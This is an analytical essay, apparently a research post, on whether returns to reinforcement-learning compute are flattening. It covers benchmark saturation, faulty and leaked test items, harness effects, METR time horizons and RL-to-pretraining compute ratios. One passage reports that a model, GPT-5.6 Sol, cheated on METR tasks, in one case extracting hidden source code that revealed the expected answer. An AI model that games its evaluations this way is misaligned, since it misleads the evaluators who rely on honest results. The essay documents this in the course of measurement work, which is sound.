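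This is a good reason not to apply a 2024 slope to a 2026 model. It also makes the sign harder to interpret, because if a developer improves its recipe between two models, the measured gain per tenfold increase in compute includes the effect of the better recipe. A steady gain could therefore hide falling returns to compute alone.

Developers have also put much of their effort since o3 into applying RL outside mathematics and programming. Suppose a company uses ten times more RL compute and devotes most of the increase to office work and customer service. Its model's AIME score might hardly move, so the gain per tenfold increase would fall sharply on that test even though the extra RL had improved the model at those other tasks.

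In its reply, Epoch AI expects the cost of long reasoning to be less persistent than Ord fears. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Allowing for a higher price per token, the same score became about three times cheaper in eight months. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at five to ten times cheaper each year, though small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks. We therefore can't assume that reasoning gets longer with each new model. Some of the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute may have gone into shorter answers, which a comparison of top scores would miss.

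### Can longer reasoning replace RL?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, raised a different objection in the public discussion of Ord's essay. More inference raises a model's score only until it reaches a plateau, and he argued that RL raises the plateau. GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both get a great deal of inference compute. He asked whether xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by giving the version that had only been through pretraining 100 times more inference compute. If it couldn't, then an exchange rate between RL and inference holds only for tasks that both models can do.

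Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that after paying for RL during training, a developer also has to pay for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. He said his main claim was that growth in compute would contribute less to progress, and his secondary claim was that progress itself would slow.

Kokotajlo accepted that later models will need longer reasoning but expected the next three tenfold increases in RL compute to bring at least as much benefit as the previous three. He thought customers would pay for the extra inference because the models would complete longer and more valuable tasks. Ord doubted that this would work for ordinary consumers, many of whom pay about $1 a day. A thousandfold increase in inference would raise that to $1,000 a day. He was less sure about industrial uses such as programming.

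Neither could settle the matter with data, because no one outside the companies has versions of a frontier model trained with different amounts of RL to test at different reasoning lengths. Epoch AI agrees with Kokotajlo on one point, that RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference.

The exchange shows that comparing models at "the same reasoning length" is a choice about what to measure. On MATH level 5, the first round of RL added 6 points at equal length and 34 points when each model reasoned at its own length. The smaller gain is the right measure of how much a model's reasoning improved per token, and the larger is the right measure of what RL made possible. Either can warn of saturation if used consistently. Switching between them is misleading, because a series that starts at 34 and continues at 6 will look like a collapse.

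### A shallow slope is not a falling one

None of Ord's evidence shows the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute shrinking. He describes a low but steady return, with OpenAI's points lying on a fairly straight line across four tenfold increases. He says this line is presumably the middle of a larger S-curve, which would mean that returns eventually flatten, but he is predicting that flattening, not observing it.

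Whether each tenfold increase in RL compute adds fewer points may not matter much for a developer's budget, since even a steady return can become unaffordable. At 15.5 points per tenfold increase, RL compute that grows tenfold every four months adds about 46 points a year on a test where scores still have room to rise. If growth slows to fourfold a year (0.6 of a tenfold increase on a log scale) because RL has caught up with the developer's overall compute budget, the same return adds about 9 points a year, a drop of four-fifths.

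The shallow slope is almost no evidence about whether the gains from RL compute are flattening. The slope does make it more damaging when RL compute catches up with developers' budgets, because each tenfold increase they can no longer afford would have brought a worthwhile gain.

The slope may also be low partly because attempts get longer during training. Ord suggested this after a reader of his essay questioned his first explanation, that RL learns very little from each operation, by his estimate less than a ten-thousandth of the information that pretraining gets. The reader pointed out that a constant inefficiency would shift the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without flattening it. During DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If attempt length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total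 compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. A score that rises steadily with each tenfold increase in steps then rises half as fast with each tenfold increase in compute.

Ord wasn't sure this was right. If it is, the slope partly reflects a tendency of the models that developers can control, for example with a length penalty, and the slope could rise again without any change in how well RL works per step.

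A straight-line trend in RL gains is weak evidence that the gains will continue. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line on a logarithmic axis and the S-shaped formula of Khatri and colleagues to RL curves, and both fitted almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Their extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and more erratic in programming and planning. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is less than a third of a tenfold increase, so even a very good fit supports a forecast for only that part of the next tenfold.

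### Points or log-odds

Another problem with the o3 curve is that the score can't keep rising by 15.5 points with each tenfold increase, because the next one would take it from 88% to 103.5%. Ord makes a similar point about his charts of reasoning length. He says that scores can't follow a straight line indefinitely, and that an S-shaped trend is probably more accurate near 0% or 100%.

The usual remedy is to measure in log-odds. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An accuracy of 26% gives odds of 0.35 and log-odds of −1.05, and 88% gives 7.3 and 1.99. The log-odds rose by 3.04 over four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 0.76 per increase, so each one slightly more than doubled the odds on average.

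The table shows two curves that both rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. One gains the same number of percentage points with each increase, and the other gains the same amount in log-odds.

| RL compute | Score with steady points | Log-odds gained | Score with steady log-odds | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | | 26% | |
| 10 | 41.5% | 0.70 | 42.9% | 16.9 |
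| 100 | 57% | 0.63 | 61.6% | 18.7 |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 0.69 | 77.4% | 15.8 |
| 10,000 | 88% | 1.02 | 88.0% | 10.6 |
| 100,000 | impossible | | 94.0% | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | impossible | | 97.1% | 3.1 |

Up to 88%, the two curves never differ by more than five points, about the error someone could make reading a small chart. Above 88%, they lead to opposite conclusions. If o3's successor used ten times more RL compute and scored 94%, the gain would have dropped from 15.5 points to 6, which would look like saturation, but the gain in log-odds would not have changed. If the successor scored only 90%, the gain would be 0.2 in log-odds, about a quarter of the earlier rate, and that would be a real sign of flattening.

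However, it is hard to tell 90% from 94% on AIME. The contest has two papers a year with 15 questions each, so the difference is about one question. Errors in the test also distort log-odds. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 95%, and its log-odds will stop rising there too.

Another possible scale comes from Tan and colleagues' power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the remaining failures. On the o3 chart, failures fell from 74% to 12%, a cut of about 37% for each tenfold increase, and another such cut would give a score of 92%. No one has shown which scale is right for reasoning models. Zheng and colleagues' agents followed a straight line more closely in Elo, a log-odds scale for the chance of winning, than in raw game scores, which is mild evidence for log-odds. It is safer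 to use tests on which the models score between about 20% and 80%, where points and log-odds mostly agree.

### What developers have published in 2026

Several developers have published RL curves for their 2026 models, but the figures are not yet enough to calculate the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute for any of three informative cases.

Meta's curves for Muse Spark show the share of training problems that the model solves on a single attempt and the share that it solves at least once in 16 attempts. Both rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of RL steps. The continued rise in the second share suggests the model was still learning to solve new problems, although these are problems it trained on. If RL were only making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, that share would level off while the single-attempt share caught up with it. Accuracy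 on held-out tasks also rose smoothly. But a tenfold increase in steps could mean anything from ten to a hundred times more compute, depending on how the length of the attempts changed.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has the same limitation and some others. It reports gains that stay proportional to the logarithm of training over many thousands of steps on AIME 2025, recent competitive-programming problems and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. But during training, Microsoft AI repeatedly doubled the token limit for each attempt, from 8,000 to 128,000. A late step could therefore use many times more compute than an early one, and part of the rise in scores comes from longer reasoning.

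The base model changed as well. When Microsoft AI had a better one, or when numerical errors made a run collapse, it collected about a million successful attempts from earlier training, trained a fresh model to imitate them and continued RL from there. This preserved the progress but makes it unclear how much RL compute the final model had used. The long straight climb is evidence that a developer can keep RL going for thousands of steps if it is willing to repair and restart it, but it doesn't measure returns to compute. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. If another tenfold increase in RL compute added 0.76 in log-odds, as it did on OpenAI's chart, the score would rise only to about 98.6%, so the test has little room to measure further gains.

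Xiaomi comes closest to making the calculation possible, because it plots scores against money spent. Each step of its run used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts, which averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. The run cost $2.6 million for the Pro model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. Writing the attempts accounted for 43.8% of Pro's cost, updating the model 43.5% and grading 12.7%. On DeepSWE, Pro's score rose from 58.4% to 72.6% over 30 steps and Flash's from 48.7% to 65.7%.

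These endpoints don't give a gain per tenfold increase, because RL spending started at zero and its rise to $2.6 million can't be measured in tenfolds. The last tenfold increase ran from step 3 to step 30. If the score at step 3 was no lower than at the start, the gain over that stretch was at most 14.2 points for Pro and 17.0 for Flash, or 0.64 and 0.70 in log-odds. It was 12.8 and 15.3 points if scores rose in proportion to spending, and less if most of the improvement came in the first few steps. An outsider could narrow this down using Xiaomi's plot of the scores in between and its published running log, but scores fluctuate between checkpoints, so a single reading at step 3 would be unreliable.

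Comparing Pro with Flash doesn't isolate the effect of spending on scores, because Pro is also a larger model. Its size is the main reason it cost about three times as much for the same number of steps.

Reasoning length is again a problem, since token use generally rose along with the scores. Xiaomi also found that length can determine whether a run keeps improving. In two smaller runs on programming tasks alone, it trained Flash with and without an extra grader that compared successful attempts and favoured the better ones. Without the grader, the attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. With it, length grew slowly and the pass rate was still rising at step 52. Someone who saw only the run without the grader might have mistaken the effect of length for saturation.

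The main run was also short. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that each model finished its roughly 750,000 attempts in under six days. At the same cost per step, a run ten times longer would take the same machines about two months and cost Xiaomi about $26 million for Pro. Its score would allow a first clean comparison between two successive tenfold increases in RL compute on a model of this size.

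## When a benchmark stops rising, is the cause the training or the test?

The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute depends on the test as well as the training. Scores level off when a test has no hard questions left or when correct answers to some of its questions are marked wrong. Leaked answers can keep scores rising after real progress has slowed. Several of the best-known benchmarks had one of these problems in 2026.

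### Tests that run out of hard questions

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI announced it in July 2025, the best model, o4-mini, solved three of 48 problems (6.25%), according to Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set (97.6%). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounded this to 98% and called the test saturated.

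The best model is one problem short of 100% on Tier 4, so the next model can improve by one problem at most. A plot of Tier 4 scores by date will show a steep climb followed by a flat line, whatever happens to the returns from RL. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't help when only one problem is left.

Part of the jump from 38% to 97.6% came from repairs to the test. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and one of the faults was in its own grader. Its June revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the older scores were probably too low.

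In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI had earlier estimated how much of FrontierMath the models of the GPT-5 period could solve with unlimited attempts. It ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times, and the share of problems solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. All the available runs of all models together solved 57%, and Epoch AI estimated that repeating them indefinitely would not bring the total to 70%. GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly all of the hardest tier. Repeated attempts can show that one model is close to its limit, but not how much later models will solve.

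New tests can become too easy almost immediately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for hacking tests, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The last two models look equally good by success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median run that took about 15 hours and cost $168. Time and cost can still show progress when the success rate no longer can.

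### Faulty problems and leaked answers

Progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to be slowing. The benchmark consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves a problem if its code change passes tests it can't see. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset.

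Its auditors examined the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests depended on details of one particular implementation. One test required a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so many valid fixes failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

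The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, so a model at 80.9% would have less than three points left to gain. On this evidence alone, the slowdown came mostly from the test.

But leaked answers had also raised the scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning identified from memory the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem, which suggests this material was in their training data.

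The two faults distort the score in opposite directions, and their combined effect can be large. Suppose a model scores 80.9%, or about 404 problems. If it solved none of the 82 flawed problems, it solved 97% of the 418 sound ones and has almost no room left to improve on the test. If memory helped it solve 31 of the flawed problems, the same score means it solved only 89% of the sound ones, and a slowdown at that level would be more worrying.

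OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has since found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. If all those faults blocked correct solutions, scores would level off at about 70%.

A leaked test can also hide a real slowdown, because a model may score well by remembering solutions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, as the technology site noze reported in *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the drop may be because the new tasks are harder. Either way, only the rebuilt version leaves room to measure further progress.

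### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and the test takes into account how many actions that requires. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model.

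| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's training was the same throughout, so anyone who compared an older model's score in the Standard harness with Astra's score in the Provider Adapter harness would credit training with up to 37 points that came from software.

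Whether ARC-AGI-3 is exhausted, meaning it can no longer measure improvement, also depends on the harness. In the Standard harness, going from no reasoning to maximum reasoning adds 27.5 points, and a better model would have room to score higher. In the Provider Adapter harness, the same change adds 1.9 points, and scores at different settings follow no clear order.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and it is also the better choice for detecting saturation. But a model that reasons better and still takes poor notes might score little higher with it, and a reader could mistake the effect of poor notes for falling returns to RL. The score in a developer's own harness is a useful check on that, at least until that score also reaches the maximum.

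### Tasks that are too short

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success as a function of task length:

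chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works on them.

The method needs tasks both shorter and longer than h. If a model solves 70% of the tasks that take people 16 hours, its horizon is about 37 hours when b is 1 and 66 hours when b is 0.6. With few longer tasks, there is too little data to tell which value of b is right. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

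The next model it evaluated showed how bad the problem could be. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
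|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. Under its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out. METR had added Opus 4.6 to its chart four months earlier. From the strict figure alone, a reader could have concluded that progress had stopped, whereas the generous figure would have shown it speeding up enormously.

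More RL could plausibly make cheating worse, because RL reinforces whatever the grader rewards, including successful tricks. But METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats.

The 16-hour limit came from METR's old tasks. In November 2026, METR published an updated suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that on the new tasks, models such as GPT-6 Astra can do work that takes a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

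Even within its range, the time horizon is an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved at a constant rate would progress quickly through the short tasks and then appear to slow down.

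The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The blogger could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

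Another suite measures time horizons when models answer without writing out any reasoning, so it might have separated better reasoning from longer reasoning. But GPT-6 Astra is already near the top of the range the suite can measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, which is too wide a range to compare with its successor's.

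### Combining many tests

If each test has its own faults, an average of many should be more reliable. The best-known combined measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a method from educational testing called item-response theory. This method can compare people who sat different exams, as long as enough people sat more than one of them. Epoch AI estimates one capability figure for each model, plus a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, and chooses the values that best reproduce the published scores:

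expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and models' capability rises by 15 points a year from 150, their scores will be 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. The yearly gains in score shrink from 32 percentage points to 13 to 4. The index corrects for this and rises at a constant rate, as long as somebody keeps producing harder benchmarks to measure the improvement.

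Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. These rates are close enough to treat as one steady trend, which is good evidence that progress in released models had not slowed overall by September 2026.

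A benchmark index reflects everything a developer does to improve a model, not just RL. Suppose that RL compute grows a hundredfold in a year, each tenfold increase adds 5 points to the index, and the developer's other work adds another 5. The index rises by 15. If RL compute grows a hundredfold again the next year, but each tenfold increase adds only 2 points and the other work adds 11, the index still rises by 15, even though the gain from RL has fallen by more than half.

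Those other sources may be growing at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research. METR found that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR's judgment about compute covers the total, so RL's share could still have changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

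The result also depends on which models the index includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue for a steady rate with a single jump based on Anthropic's public models alone, but he thinks the argument fails once the company's unreleased models are included. An outsider's index could also overstate recent progress if a company's newest runs disappointed but it kept releasing models at a regular pace from a stock of older improvements.

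Another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, shows how a changing formula can make scores hard to compare. Its best score was 58 in late September 2026. By late November, when the index had reached version 5.0.1, several leading models had tied at 62, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Without scores for the September models on the new version, nobody can tell how much of the four-point difference is progress.

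Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *General capability* (2026). To say that progress is slowing, we need a scale on which each point means the same amount of improvement, and he argues that no measure of AI capability provides one. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. The Epoch index defines equal steps by a convention about how the odds of success change, which makes its steps consistent with each other but doesn't make them equal in any practical sense.

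If Lewis is right, flattening returns are hard to demonstrate, because the definition compares the sizes of successive gains, and those depend on the scale. A complete stop is easier to demonstrate. If a model with ten times the RL compute does no better on a sound test with plenty of room for improvement, that result holds on any scale. When scores are still rising, a reader can at least check whether the gains are shrinking in points, in log-odds and in task length, and distrust a slowdown that shows up on only one of them.

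### Choosing a test that can show saturation

A test needs to be hard enough that even the last model in the comparison scores well below the maximum. At the pace models improved in 2026, a benchmark on which today's best model scores 60% may be useless two releases later. A suite whose tasks vary widely in difficulty stays useful longer than one built around a single level.

Detecting a slowdown between successive gains takes more problems than most hard benchmarks have, because the comparison combines the errors of three models' scores. For scores near 50%, its standard error is roughly 19 percentage points on a 43-problem test and 5.5 on a 500-problem test. Detecting a drop in the gain from 15 points to 7.5 with reasonable confidence would take about 1,000 problems. These figures are cautious, because testing all three models on the same problems reduces the error, as does averaging several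 attempts at each problem.

Secret problems make a better test than public ones. When a developer has access to only some of a benchmark's problems, comparing its model's scores on the two sets can help check for leaks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept private. These scores show no sign that access helped, but a few dozen problems can't prove much, and Epoch AI didn't consider even the 30-point gap statistically significant.

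Comparisons between models should keep the rule on cheating fixed, along with the test, the harness and the reasoning length. When a score levels off, someone should inspect the remaining failures, as OpenAI's engineers did, before blaming the training. That work is slow and expensive, but without it, a plateau caused by impossible problems looks the same as one caused by the training.

The kind of task also matters, because RL has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour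 tidy tasks with clear answers. He points to OpenAI's data on work inside the company, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from extrapolating METR's chart.

These findings suggest that RL's gains carry over poorly to messier work. They don't show that returns are flattening in the areas where developers train most, since a model could keep improving at programming for years without becoming a good judge of research ideas. If scores stalled in programming or mathematics on a sound test that still left room for improvement, that would be more direct evidence of flattening returns, because developers have applied RL there the longest.

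## What does the ratio of RL to pretraining compute reveal?

Developers divide their compute between pretraining and RL before they have a finished model to test, so a loss of confidence in RL might change that division before it affects any benchmark. The ratio, r, is RL compute divided by the compute used to pretrain the base model. It is a good guide to how much RL can still grow without adding much to the total cost of training. It is much weaker evidence about whether returns are flattening, because developers also change the ratio for reasons unrelated to RL, such as switching to a better base model or getting more chips.

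### What another tenfold increase costs

Count pretraining as 1 unit of compute. RL then takes r units, and training as a whole takes 1 + r. If the developer multiplies RL by k and leaves pretraining alone, the total becomes 1 + kr, so total training compute grows by a factor of

(1 + k × r) / (1 + r)

| RL-to-pretraining ratio (r) | Growth in total compute if RL doubles | Growth in total compute if RL grows tenfold |
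|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 9.2 |

If pretraining compute stays fixed, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by about 9% when the ratio of RL to pretraining compute is 0.01, and about ninefold when the ratio is 10. Most of the change happens between ratios of 0.1, where the total less than doubles, and 1, where it grows more than fivefold. A developer that scales RL tenfold with every model can cross that range in a single release, after which the next tenfold increase takes far more compute relative to the total.

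A ratio measured in operations understates RL's share of chip time, which is what developers pay for, if RL uses chips less fully than pretraining. According to Epoch AI, large training runs tend to reach 30–40% of a chip's peak speed, but the rate for RL could be different. If RL reached only 10% while pretraining reached 30–40%, a ratio of 0.2 in operations would be 0.6 to 0.8 in chip time.

Experiments also add to the cost. Epoch AI says that a developer may have to run many trials in parallel to find out which problems and graders work, and that even fairly open companies haven't disclosed what this costs. Suppose such trials make RL five times as expensive as the final run alone, while pretraining needs none. A developer with a ratio of 0.1 based on the final run would then have a ratio of 0.5 with trials included. If the trials grew in proportion to the final run, a tenfold increase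 in RL would multiply the developer's total training cost by 4, compared with 1.8 without trials.

### When RL catches up with the budget

In May 2025, Epoch AI used this reasoning to forecast a slowdown. It had no compute figures for o1 or o3, so it used R1, which scored about as well as o1, as a stand-in. It estimated that R1's RL stage took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while the largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times as much. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, RL would close that gap in about eleven months. Amodei's remark that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on RL also implied that RL would soon approach the scale of the largest runs, since $200 million buys about 10²⁶ FLOP at Epoch AI's prices.

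From then on, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total. The table shows a developer that starts at r = 0.01 and whose training compute quadruples each year. It keeps pretraining compute fixed and gives all the growth to RL, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 10 points to its score.

| Year | Total compute | RL compute | Growth in RL compute | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 0.01 | | |
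| 1 | 4.04 | 3.04 | 304-fold | 24.8 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 5.0-fold | 7.0 |
| 3 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 4.2-fold | 6.2 |

The yearly gain falls by almost three-quarters in the second year because of budget catch-up, even though each tenfold increase in compute still brings the same return. After that drop, the gain holds steady at about 6 points a year for as long as the budget keeps growing fourfold annually, whereas flattening returns would make it keep shrinking towards zero.

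The ratio shows when to expect progress to slow. If a developer's progress slows just as its ratio passes 1, budget catch-up is enough to explain it. If progress slows while the ratio is still 0.05, the developer could have increased RL compute tenfold while raising total compute by less than 50%, so something other than the budget must be holding progress back.

### What the known ratios measure

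Estimates of the ratio for particular models vary widely in quality. One outside estimate, by Epoch AI, is for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The model's RL stage had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt, the midpoint of a graph in Microsoft's report, which gives about 460 million tokens in total. At six operations per token for each of the model's 14 billion parameters, that comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the pretraining compute.

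Khatri and colleagues cite a ratio of RL to pretraining compute of 3.75% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, measured in GPU-hours. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ege Erdil estimated a ratio of about 20% for R1, measured in operations, on the basis that the RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens.

The difference in units doesn't explain the gap. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its theoretical peak, so 100,000 GPU-hours could supply at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well below Erdil's 6 × 10²³. At a more realistic 30% of peak, R1-Zero's RL run would have used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3.6% of pretraining, which agrees with Khatri and colleagues. R1 is a different model and went through RL more than once, but its RL would have needed more than five times as much compute as R1-Zero's to reach Erdil's figure. It seems more likely that his reconstruction was too high.

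Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had an RL stage slightly larger than R1-Zero's. It took 140,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 30% of peak. The model's ratio was only 0.4% because Nvidia built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. The two RL stages are similar in size but their ratios differ almost tenfold, so a low ratio may reflect the base model's pretraining compute more than the amount of RL.

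In July 2025, only two months after Epoch AI's forecast, xAI's chart for Grok 4 gave the first sign that a leading developer had reached a ratio of about 1. But the chart comes from a launch video, and outsiders can't check what xAI counted as RL.

Figures from 2026 are higher still. In February, the AI coding company Cursor said in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training its coding model, meaning all the training after the base model, had used more compute than pretraining the base model. For Composer 2, Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute had come from the base, according to *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) in The Indian Express. Cursor's product page for Composer 2.5 puts the share of compute spent on "additional training and RL" at 85%.

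| Model | Ratio | What it compares | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | below 0.0001 | RL with pretraining | Epoch AI's estimate, with attempt length read off a graph |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 0.004 | RL with pretraining of the larger parent model | Nvidia's GPU-hours, with an assumed chip speed |
| R1-Zero | 0.0375 | RL with pretraining, in GPU-hours | Cited by Khatri and colleagues and consistent with a check in FLOP |
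| R1 | about 0.2 | RL with pretraining, in FLOP | Reconstruction from token counts, probably too high |
| Grok 4 | about 1 | RL with pretraining | xAI's launch chart |
| Composer 1.5 | above 1 | All post-training with pretraining of the base | Cursor's statement, with no exact figure |
| Composer 2 | about 3 | All of Cursor's training with the base | An executive's rounded remark |
| Composer 2.5 | about 5.7 | All of Cursor's training with the base | Cursor's product page |

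The ratios for Composer 2 and 2.5 overstate RL's share of compute because they count continued pretraining together with RL. Before RL, Cursor trained the base model further on a large body of text that was mostly code. If a third of Cursor's own compute for Composer 2 had gone into this continued pretraining, the ratio of RL to all pretraining compute would have been 1 instead of 3.

### How the Composer ratio moved

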